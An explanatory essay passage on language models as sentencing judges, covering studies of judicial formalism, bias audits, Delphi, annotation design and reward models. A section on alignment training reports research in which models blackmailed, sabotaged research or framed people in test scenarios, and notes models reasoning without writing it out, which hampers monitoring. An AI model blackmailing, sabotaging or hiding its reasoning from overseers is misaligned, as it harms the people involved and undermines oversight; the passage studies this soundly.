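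The tool was still in use in Sabah and Sarawak in December 2025, when Chief Justice Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh said that magistrates were not bound by it, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. Whether it is used on the peninsula is less clear, because the University of Oxford's survey lists the sentencing tools as nationwide but the Chief Justice said the judiciary was still exploring their use there. As of July 2026, Malaysia had no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings. The government expects to table a bill in early 2027 that would require testing and human oversight of high-risk AI systems, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). The bill would affect the courts if sentencing counts as high-risk.

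The Chief Justice gave two examples of cases that call for a human judge: a serial thief facing his eleventh charge and a parent who steals to feed a hungry baby. A tool like this one could handle the first, because its inputs include the criminal record and judges have sentenced many repeat offenders. But none of its inputs records that a defendant stole to feed a child, and the closest is marital status.

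## Language models as sentencing judges

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a whole case file instead of a form with fixed boxes. If the file says that a parent stole to feed a hungry baby, the model has that information. Unlike with the Malaysian tool, developers train it on an enormous range of text, including published judgments, and then adjust it in further training, so its sentencing doesn't simply reproduce one court's past decisions. Researchers have tested how such models judge by giving them cases that human judges have also decided.

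### Closer to the average than the judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares 123 retired judges with GPT, Gemini and Claude. Judges and models sentenced the offenders in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried prompting the models with a bare request, a request with examples, and a request to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Every model also deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did.

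The study presents this as evidence of accuracy. It accepts that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that a model that comes closer than the judges do to their own average must also be closer to "any plausible ground truth".

Matching the average that well is easier than it sounds. If the judges' sentences have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a judge's expected squared distance from the mean is σ². A model that always answers *c* has a squared distance of (*c* − μ)², so it does better than the judges whenever *c* is less than one standard deviation from μ. If the judges average 60 months with a standard deviation of 24, a program that prints any fixed number between 36 and 84 will pass without using any facts of the case. With absolute distances instead of squared ones, the range is a little narrower, about 0.8σ on each side of the mean if the sentences are normally distributed.

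Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a model is closer to the right sentence. Suppose the right sentence is 36 months and the judges' average is 60, so they share a bias of 24 months. A judge's expected squared error is 24² + 24², or 1,152. A model that always answers 80 months passes because it is only 20 months from the judges' average, but its squared error is 44², or 1,936. A model that always answered 60 would have a squared error of 576, and it would beat the typical judge whatever the right sentence was. The study's inference is therefore valid for a model that reproduces the judges' average, but not for every model that is closer to that average than the judges are.

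The benchmark also penalises mercy, because a retired judge who shortened a sentence out of compassion would count as less accurate than a colleague who gave the usual term.

Two cases give little indication of whether a model responds to differences between offenders. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study that used real cases, provides better evidence. It found that the models' sentences were about as severe as the courts' and correlated strongly with them, which could not happen if a model gave every offender the same sentence. *AI in terrorism sentencing* also found that AI predictions came close to the sentences of Israeli civilian and military courts for attempted murder, but that AI had significant difficulty with the particulars of individual cases, on which equity depends.

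### A war-crimes appeal

Experiments that change one feature of a case at a time are more revealing. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated one that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for 31 US federal judges. The case is an appeal against a conviction rather than a sentence, but the experiment tests whether legally irrelevant sympathy for a defendant affects the decision.

The judges sat as an international tribunal hearing the appeal of a Yugoslav army chief who had been convicted of aiding crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. The main legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his aid towards those crimes. Half the judges received an earlier decision that did not require this proof, which favoured upholding the conviction. The others received one that did, which favoured overturning it. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant. One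 version of him deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, while the other ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from summaries it had written. Their reported differences and effect sizes imply the following rates of upholding the conviction. The last column comes from Spamann and Klöhn's later experiment with 91 law students.

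| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | GPT-4o | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 100% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | 83% | 80% | 60% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 88% | 72% | 61% |

Overall, the judges upheld 56 percent of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 93 percent of the unsympathetic one's. GPT-4o upheld 90 and 84 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Precedent affected GPT-4o, which upheld 98 percent of convictions when the earlier decision supported doing so and 76 percent when it didn't. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning it applies legal rules and ignores other considerations, as the students mostly did.

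GPT-4o upheld three-quarters of the convictions that precedent favoured overturning, which Posner and Saran suggest may reflect a general bias towards upholding convictions. Those rulings weren't necessarily wrong, because the earlier decisions were persuasive rather than binding.

The evidence about the judges is also limited. Nearly all of their response to sympathy came from the versions where precedent favoured upholding the conviction. Each version had only about eight judges, so one changed vote would shift its rate by more than ten percentage points. The judges were also more likely to uphold the conviction when precedent was against doing so, an anomaly that Posner and Saran think may be due to the small sample. They add that remorse could arguably have some legal relevance, as a sign that the defendant lacked criminal intent.

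The hundred runs are more like one judge deciding each file 25 times than like a hundred different judges, so the variation among them corresponds to occasion noise.

### Prompting for a more human judge

Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They describe these attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited.

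Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. They ran six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, using short descriptions of cases in which law and justice conflicted. The paper's summary infers that formalism is deeply embedded in model architecture. A few failed prompts can't establish this, because training could also make a model resist them, and other experiments show that instructions can change a model's decisions dramatically.

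The models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. People balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less formalist but still much more rigid than people. Requiring them to give reasons or supplying precedents made little difference.

Equity in Aristotle's sense requires considering law and justice together. These models could respond to considerations of justice but did not combine them with the law. If a model applies either the law or justice depending on its instructions, someone else has to identify the cases that call for an exception before the model reads them.

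A similar gap appears when people can choose whether to enforce a right. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes experiments in which people sometimes waived their contractual rights, or even shared a loss, when the other party suffered genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss. Its answers treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct, so a narrow view of its role does not fully explain the result.

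### A car accident and a damages cap

Federal judges rarely hear war crimes cases, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges a more ordinary dispute.

A woman is badly injured in a car that her friend is driving. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge has to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which has no cap.

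In half the versions the judge sits in Wyoming, whose rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others the judge sits in South Dakota, whose standard favours the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, with both people always living in the other state. They also varied which person was more sympathetic, by changing details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

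GPT-5 gave the answer the designers considered legally correct in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions. The judges did so 52 percent of the time. The table breaks down the judges' rate.

| Law the judge must apply | Designers' answer | Injured woman more sympathetic | Driver more sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | Cap | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming's rule | No cap | 100% | 75% |
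| South Dakota's standard | Cap | 18% | 33% |
| South Dakota's standard | No cap | 54% | 75% |

Neither GPT-5 nor the judges showed a statistically significant response to sympathy overall. Under Wyoming's rule, every judge followed the law when it favoured the more sympathetic person. This pattern did not appear under South Dakota's standard, and each version had only about eight judges.

Posner and Saran suggest, as Klerman and Spamann had, that the judges were trying to do justice. The file described the woman's injuries in gruesome detail, and a judge may think it unfair to deny any victim full compensation, likeable or not. Courts in fourteen states have struck down similar caps. The judges applied the cap 31 percent of the time, although the experiment's designers thought it should apply in 46 percent of their cases. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under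 the standard, which fits the idea that standards give judges more room to act on their sense of justice.

But dislike of caps explains only part of the judges' behaviour. They departed from the designers' answer in 48 percent of cases, with a net reduction of 15 points in the use of the cap. Judges must therefore have avoided a required cap in about 31 or 32 percent of cases and imposed an unrequired one in about 16 or 17 percent. So about a third of the departures cost the injured woman $500,000. In South Dakota, 46 percent of judges imposed an unrequired cap on her even when she was the more sympathetic person. Compassion for her can't explain this, though some judges may have preferred to apply the law of the place where the accident happened.

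The designers' answer is also less certain in South Dakota than in Wyoming. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard always requires the law of the shared home state, so some judges may have been using discretion it allowed. GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota shows that it adopted the designers' interpretation every time, but other interpretations may have been open to a judge.

### Better judges or worse ones?

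One could conclude from both experiments that language models would treat people more equally than judges do. Two accident victims with the same injuries would receive the same compensation, regardless of who heard their cases. Posner and Saran are more inclined to defend the judges. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so unless students are better than professionals at judging, GPT-4o must be worse.

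This argument assumes that the qualities that make professionals better judges also caused them to depart from the law in the experiment. Professionals could be better at other things, such as assessing witnesses or running a trial, and still be worse at ignoring an irrelevant fact about a defendant. The judges also disagreed with one another, often reaching opposite results on identical files in the accident experiment. If experience had taught them when a rule produces injustice, they should have tended to make exceptions in the same cases.

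### The law's official story

Posner attributes the models' formalism mainly to their learning from what judges write. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he called those writings the "official story" of law. Written opinions present a decision as the result of legal rules and omit the other motives and pressures that influenced it.

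In the war-crimes experiment, the judges' decisions varied with the defendant's character, but Posner and Saran report that none of the judges' written explanations mentioned sympathy. A model trained on those explanations would learn to discuss precedent. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that further training on published opinions would teach a model to consider sympathy, though it might learn a statistical association between certain kinds of case and certain outcomes.

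Judges' written reasons leave out some of the considerations that affect their sentencing decisions, which creates a problem for anyone who wants a model to judge as people do. If developers train the model to copy judges' decisions, it will have to either give reasons that are not its real ones or admit to considerations that judges omit. Training it to follow the written reasons instead will make it stricter than any real court.

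Posner and Saran consider another explanation, that developers build respect for the rule of law into their models through later training. Some of their results suggest that written opinions are not the only cause. In the accident case, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the designers' answer every time, but the older GPT-4o tended to avoid the cap, as the judges had. All three models presumably learned from much the same published law, so the difference is more likely to come from the newer models' greater ability or from the training that teaches them to reason step by step. Researchers could investigate this by giving the case to the same model before and after that training.

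### Lenient models

Formalist models are sometimes lenient. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 Israeli parole cases involving sexual, drug and violent offences. The models' recommendations matched the human decisions in 56 to 68 percent of cases and consistently leaned towards rehabilitation. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models returned guilty verdicts 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people.

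A model's lean toward leniency that persists across types of offence resembles the difference in overall severity between a mild judge and a harsh one. It benefits prisoners whether or not they have grounds for leniency. To test whether a model shows mercy, researchers would have to compare its sentences for otherwise identical files with and without such a ground, such as a grave illness.

A model that resists sympathy can still be influenced by other irrelevant factors. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) found that the order in which GPT-4o received incriminating and exonerating evidence affected its judgments of guilt. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2, and changing the prompt did not reliably remove it.

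### Auditing sixteen models for bias

The largest search for such influences is JudiFair, a test that Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMs on Trial*. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and chose 65 features that should not affect a sentence, with 161 possible values in total. Some features concerned the defendant or victim, such as sex and wealth, and others concerned the proceedings, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. They wrote each value into each judgment, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts. For some features, they excluded crimes to which the feature was legally relevant, as occupation is to bribery.

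Researchers asked 16 language models for criminal sentences, presenting each version of a case separately so that a model couldn't compare them. With randomness set to its minimum, changing one irrelevant feature changed the sentence in more than 15 percent of judgments on average.

Some of these changes could be noise, so Hu and colleagues also looked for features that moved sentences consistently in one direction. They made 96 such comparisons for each model. If a model had no bias, about ten would still appear significant by chance at the 10 percent level. Fourteen of the 15 models in the main analysis had significantly more than that.

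The biases tended to resemble those that earlier research had found in people. When sex affected sentences, women generally received shorter ones. When household registration affected them, defendants registered in rural areas tended to receive longer ones, as researchers had already found in Chinese courts. But some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so court records can't be the only source of the biases.

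Hu and colleagues found that models whose sentences were closer to judges' real sentences also had more biases. They think this is because models learn the prejudices in real judgments along with the other patterns. The Charlotte bail model's predictions similarly improved when it learned how judges responded to faces.

The more accurate models may also appear more biased partly because Hu and colleagues counted the biases that reached statistical significance. Suppose two models both add 3 percent to the sentences of poor defendants. One gives steady answers, so its estimated bias has a standard error of 1 percent, and the other gives erratic answers, so its standard error is 3 percent. Only the steady model's bias will be statistically significant. Hu and colleagues did find fewer significant biases in models with more variable answers, and they warn that randomness may hide bias. If the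 more accurate models were also steadier, part of their extra bias could be easier to detect rather than larger. Comparing the sizes of the biases, as well as the number that are significant, would help to settle this.

None of the models was a good substitute for the courts. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, or 219 percent. A sentence can't be more than 100 percent too short, so many must have been far too long, and Hu and colleagues describe the models as several times harsher than the courts overall. The pilot study of real cases mentioned earlier, which used different models and cases from another country, found that models were about as severe as judges. Most of the models in JudiFair were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step, though the one reasoning model tested was not clearly fairer. Newer models were no less biased than older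 ones.

### When the choice of model decides the case

Models can also disagree with each other while each remains consistent. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study in which Rizner and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models. They asked the models whether a party should break a contract for a more profitable opportunity if that party could fully compensate the other side.

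GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100 percent of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent. All the models correctly calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001. Rizner connects their different advice to an old dispute among legal theorists. Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a contract obliges a party only to perform or pay damages, while Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberately breaking one wrongs the other party in a way that money can't repair.

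Telling the models to act as the client's lawyer did not make them agree. Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 24.4 percentage points more often, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it 21 points less often, and GPT-5 still recommended it every time. The models did share one human tendency. On average, they were 8.9 points more likely to recommend breaking a contract that specified the damages in advance, as though setting a price made the breach permissible.

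Models also differ on moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Roth (2026), in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, quotes a study by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human answers. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured the greatest total benefit and responded little to instructions to reason otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to such instructions.

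If half of a court's litigants received advice from GPT-5 and half from Claude Opus 4.1, and each model answered at its rates in the contract study, about 92 percent of the variance in the advice would come from the difference between the two models' averages. In the 1979 sentencing survey, level noise, the corresponding differences between judges' averages, accounted for 21 percent of the variance in prison terms. The comparison is rough because the survey deliberately included very different crimes, but it shows that a court could replace noisy judges with consistent models and still have large disparities.

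Using the same model in every court would remove this disparity, but every court would then make the same errors, and an appeal to another court using that model would be unlikely to correct them. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose the models and prompts they use, check important advice against several models, and consider naming a "model of record" in the contract. Courts would have a similar reason to choose a model before seeing its answers. Otherwise, a judge could consult several models and cite one that supported the sentence she already preferred, which would hide her discretion without reducing it.

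A court that used only one company's models would still have to decide when to update them. If it had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, accident victims whose cases came later would have lost whatever protection from damages caps GPT-4o had tended to give.

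## Training on verdicts and training on reasons

Engineers who train a model on court files have to use the decisions already recorded there, but if they hire annotators instead, they can choose what to ask. They can ask for a fact (is this dog large?), a verdict (does this dog break the building's rules?), or a verdict with reasons. The first two questions produce different models even when the rule simply forbids large dogs.

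### Is the dog large, or does it break the rule?

For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented four simple codes, each with three forbidden features. Having any one of them counted as a breach. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or online comments and had 20 people label every item in each of two ways.

Some people reported only whether each feature was present, without knowing about the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a breach whenever a person reported at least one feature. Other people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. The last column shows how much more often the first method led to a finding of a breach.

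| Code | Forbidden features | Extra breaches when people labelled only facts |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; much fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in flats | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Attacks on personal characteristics such as race; threats; obscenity | Under 8 points |

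The two methods gave significantly different results for 38 percent of the meals. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, the figure was 63 percent.

Part of the gap may arise because several questions about features give more chances for error than one question about the breach. Someone who wrongly ticks "yes" a tenth of the time will report at least one of three absent features 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). But people who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, which the number of questions can't explain. They weren't just adjusting the features to fit a verdict they had already given, since asking about the features first made no significant difference to the verdicts.

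Knowing the rule's purpose does not explain the gap either. A third group labelled the features after learning that purpose, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. The results from their answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts. For meals and dogs, their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who did not know the purpose.

### Why people hesitate to declare a breach

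Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give close calls the benefit of the doubt because wrongly declaring a breach can do more harm than getting a description wrong. Calling a medium-sized dog large only misdescribes it, but wrongly saying that it breaks a rule could harm its owner. They did not test this explanation, though it fits the larger gap on disputed meals.

Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability *p* that the dog counts as large. Let *w* be the loss from wrongly declaring a breach and *m* the loss from missing one. Declaring a breach has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*w*, and letting the dog pass has an expected loss of *pm*, so she should declare a breach only if *p* is greater than *w*/(*w* + *m*). This threshold is 50 percent if the two losses are equal, and 75 percent if wrongly declaring a breach is three times as bad as missing one.

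| Annotators | How sure they are that the dog is large | "Is it large?" | "Does it break the rule?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 8 | 30% | No | No |

Twelve of these 20 annotators call the dog large, but only four say it breaks the rule. A model that returns the most common answer would flag the dog if engineers trained it on the answers about size and pass it if they trained it on the answers about the rule, even though the annotators' opinion of the dog is the same in both cases.

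This kind of leniency, giving the benefit of the doubt, differs from both equity and mercy. It helps people who may not have broken the rule, whereas mercy is for people who have. An annotator who was certain that the dog was large would say the rule was broken whichever of the two questions she was asked, and she could learn nothing about the owner from the photograph that might have moved her to make an exception.

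The models Balagopalan and colleagues trained on factual labels were harsher under all four codes. They flagged breaches where people who knew the rule had found none. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels. For forum comments, switching to verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while using a larger model with the factual labels improved it by only 2.1. Collecting more factual labels would not remove the harshness, because it is a bias rather than random noise.

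Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that developers often use factual labels for such systems because existing datasets provide them cheaply. The researchers found examples in software that checks clothing on construction sites and in software that monitors online exams.

Whether these models are wrong or merely strict depends on which answer counts as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues use the direct verdicts as their standard because the aim is to reproduce human judgment, but they leave open whether people ought to decide the facts first. A landlord who wants no large dogs at all might prefer the stricter model, while a tenant who could lose her home over a borderline case would have good reason to want the more lenient one.

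### Delphi and the moral opinions of a crowd

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, learned from verdicts on a far larger scale. It is a language model that takes a short description of an action and returns a moral judgment such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) first described the model, and a journal paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), gave a revised account.

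Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, most of them educated white Americans. The number overstates how many separate opinions people gave, because Jiang and colleagues used software to produce variations. For example, they took the judgment that it is kind to protect others' feelings and added the claim that it is rude to do so, which Delphi had to reject.

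Delphi learned to take context into account when judging an action. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing one to save a child to be okay, and killing one to please a child to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations of varying complexity to test it. When extra context made people's judgments of an action more or less favourable, Delphi's judgments always moved in the same direction, but they matched the size of the change only 74.5 percent of the time. On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4.

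For many questions, Delphi could also label an action "discretionary", meaning that the choice is up to the person. This lets it represent permission, which a model that predicts only sentences cannot do. But one of the paper's accuracy measures merges "discretionary" with "positive", because the boundary between them is often unclear. A model that confused what people may do with what they should do would not be penalised on that measure, so a high score doesn't show that Delphi could recognise when mercy is optional.

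Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi struggled with potentially unlawful acts, and that its developers considered exceptions for necessity even harder. One of their examples was stealing money to feed one's hungry children. Malaysia's Chief Justice said a similar case called for a human judge.

Visitors to Delphi's public website soon found worse failures. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. People also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the website carried a disclaimer within days.

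Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice with 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", each pairing one of 38 human rights with one of 213 groups of people. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of all the statements and about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", overall disagreement fell to 0.2 percent, though some remained for homeless people and North Koreans. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have come from treating a statement about what people are entitled to as a description of how the world treats them.

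### Can an average be a moral authority?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better accuracy could not fix Delphi. They compare Delphi with a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight was very close. Averaging worked there because anyone could check the ox's weight. They argue that moral questions have no such checkable answer, and that the average opinion often just reflects the status quo. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on judgments from those places could output that prejudice as moral judgment.

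Their second objection is to the form of Delphi's answers. If 60 percent of people disapprove of something, a survey would report that figure, and a reader could still side with the other 40 percent. Delphi would answer that the thing is wrong. Jiang and colleagues had described Delphi as a model of the moral views people hold, but Talat and colleagues reply that any system that issues moral judgments also prescribes them. There is also no one to argue with, since no single annotator holds the combined view or controls how Delphi uses it. They argue that moral views change through debate, so a system that leaves no room for debate undermines ethics even when its answers match popular opinion.

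*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) supports part of this criticism. It found that Delphi tended to mirror the moral principles of the demographic groups its annotators came from, so its average reflects those groups rather than humanity as a whole.

Jiang and colleagues accept much of this in their 2025 paper. They describe Delphi as predicting American participants' judgments, without endorsing those judgments, and say it is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions. They also argue that moral disagreement can be exaggerated, citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that found important similarities between societies' moral systems.

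Jiang and colleagues take their main answer to the problem of shared prejudice from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgments, with principles and judgments each adjusted to fit the other, a process he called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of adding such corrections.

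The first, Delphi+, used additional judgments on about 78,000 questions from the public website, many about race, gender and other identities. This reduced disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. But crowdworkers supplied these judgments too, so a prejudice common among them could survive.

The second was a hybrid system with explicit rules. It breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgment of each, and adds judgments based on ten moral principles, such as a rule against killing. A program then looks for the answer that creates the fewest contradictions. For "mass genocide for greater good", it can discard Delphi's approval of achieving a greater good and conclude that the act is wrong. The hybrid was 3.7 percent more accurate on difficult questions from the website and 2 percent less accurate on the Norm Bank.

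The hybrid partly addresses the complaint about debate, since a user can see which principle led to a judgment and object to it. But it does not complete Rawls's process, because it has no way to revise its ten principles when they conflict with a considered judgment about a case. Both systems also still give a single answer where thoughtful people disagree.

### Teaching a model to explain itself

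Developers can put principles into the training data instead of adding them afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the document that guides the Claude models explains the values the company wants them to have "and the reasons why". Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that an earlier version relied more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judgment in particular situations.

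In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons improve training. They used fictional scenarios in which a model pursuing a goal could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 percent of the time when it had the chance. The researchers trained versions of it on different data.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misconduct on the test |
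|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model acts properly | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows give the clearest evidence about reasons. In both, the model faced the same kind of scenario and behaved properly, but the explanations differed. To get the fuller explanations, the researchers temporarily added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed them before training. These instructions could also have changed other features of the responses, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. Choosing examples with a model trained on people's pairwise comparisons of answers worked even less well than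 checking only that the action was right.

The result from the advice data was more surprising because the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude discusses the risks of each option and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on such conversations carried over to scenarios where the model itself had to act, and the model also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour.

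By contrast, training on scenarios like those in the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which a developer who looked only at the test would have missed.

The benefit of training on this advice seems to depend on how well the responses express the constitution's principles, not just on whether they include an explanation. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, little better than with no additional training.

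In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. The stories could describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. Few of these texts resembled the test, but together they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later training.

These scenarios all test whether a model keeps a rule under pressure. Equity and mercy require a model to recognise when to relax a rule, and a model that refuses every chance to blackmail someone could still be no better at recognising this.

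### How far do principles carry?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training models on documents that portray AIs behaving well or badly. The bad examples made a model behave worse in settings close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason step by step. On more realistic tests, models trained on good examples scored much the same as models trained on bad ones. OpenAI used different documents, models and tests from Anthropic, so the two companies' results need not conflict, but OpenAI's show that adding documents about good behaviour doesn't reliably make a model behave well.

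Anthropic's researchers differ in emphasis. According to a summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teaching models the content of their guiding document improves how later training generalises. But Lindsey cautioned in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These claims can both be true, because principles may generalise better than examples do and still fail in many situations that nobody thought to test.

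### What a reason adds to a verdict

In the burglary example, nothing in the file showed whether the ten lenient decisions came from compassion or a good mood. If each judge had written that the burglar was the only person looking after a sick child, the record would have included that missing fact and identified it as the reason for leniency.

Reasons would also help with new kinds of case. Suppose the next burglar looks after his sick mother. The ten verdicts fit a rule that spares parents of sick children, but they fit a rule that spares anyone a sick relative depends on equally well. If the judges had explained that prison would leave the child without a carer, a model would have grounds to prefer the broader rule. It could then extend the leniency to this burglar without having seen a case like his.

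All this assumes that the judges gave their real reasons, which published opinions may omit. People often explain a decision after making it. Balagopalan and colleagues note that US Supreme Court justices vote first, and one of them then writes the opinion that justifies the result. They also cite experiments by the psychologist Keith Holyoak and others in which people's views of ambiguous evidence shifted to support the verdict they were coming to favour.

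An explanation can give good reasons for a decision even when it misstates why the decision was made. Suppose a judge is lenient with a burglar partly because the man looks well-groomed, but cites only his sick child. A model trained on the explanation would learn to consider the child and not the grooming. It would predict that judge's decisions less accurately but might make fairer ones. Training on written reasons can therefore filter out influences that people are unwilling to defend, such as prejudice. It can also filter out mercy, because judges may leave sympathy out of their opinions too.

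In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, "reasoning" meant the explanation a user sees, not the model's internal reasoning. A model trained on good explanations could learn to write them without acting on them. Blackmail fell after the training, which is evidence that the model's actions changed too, but not evidence that its stated reasons caused the change.

It may become harder to check whether a model's stated reasons affect its recommendations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so his team wants to monitor models' internal activity as well as their words. A simpler check is to change the fact a model cites as its reason and see whether its recommendation changes, as with the edited transcripts suggested for Houston.

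## Reward models trained on people who disagree

Many of the annotators who help train chatbots read a prompt and two possible answers, then pick the one they prefer without giving a reason. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjust the chatbot so that it tends to produce high-scoring answers. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

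Suppose a headteacher asks a chatbot what to do about a pupil who cheated in an exam in the week his father died. The school's rule is a two-week suspension. A strict answer (S) recommends the suspension, a merciful answer (M) recommends waiving it, and a hedging answer (H) lists considerations and recommends nothing. Annotators compare two of these at a time, and the reward model is trained on their choices to give each answer a single score.

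### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that if one answer's score exceeds another's by *d*, an annotator picks the first with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent.

Training uses the same negative-logarithm loss as the classifiers described earlier. For each choice, the loss is ln(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the picked answer's score minus the other's. If S and M are the only answers and 55 of 100 annotators pick S, the total loss is smallest when the model also gives S a 55 percent chance of being picked, which requires S to score ln(55/45), or about 0.20, higher than M.

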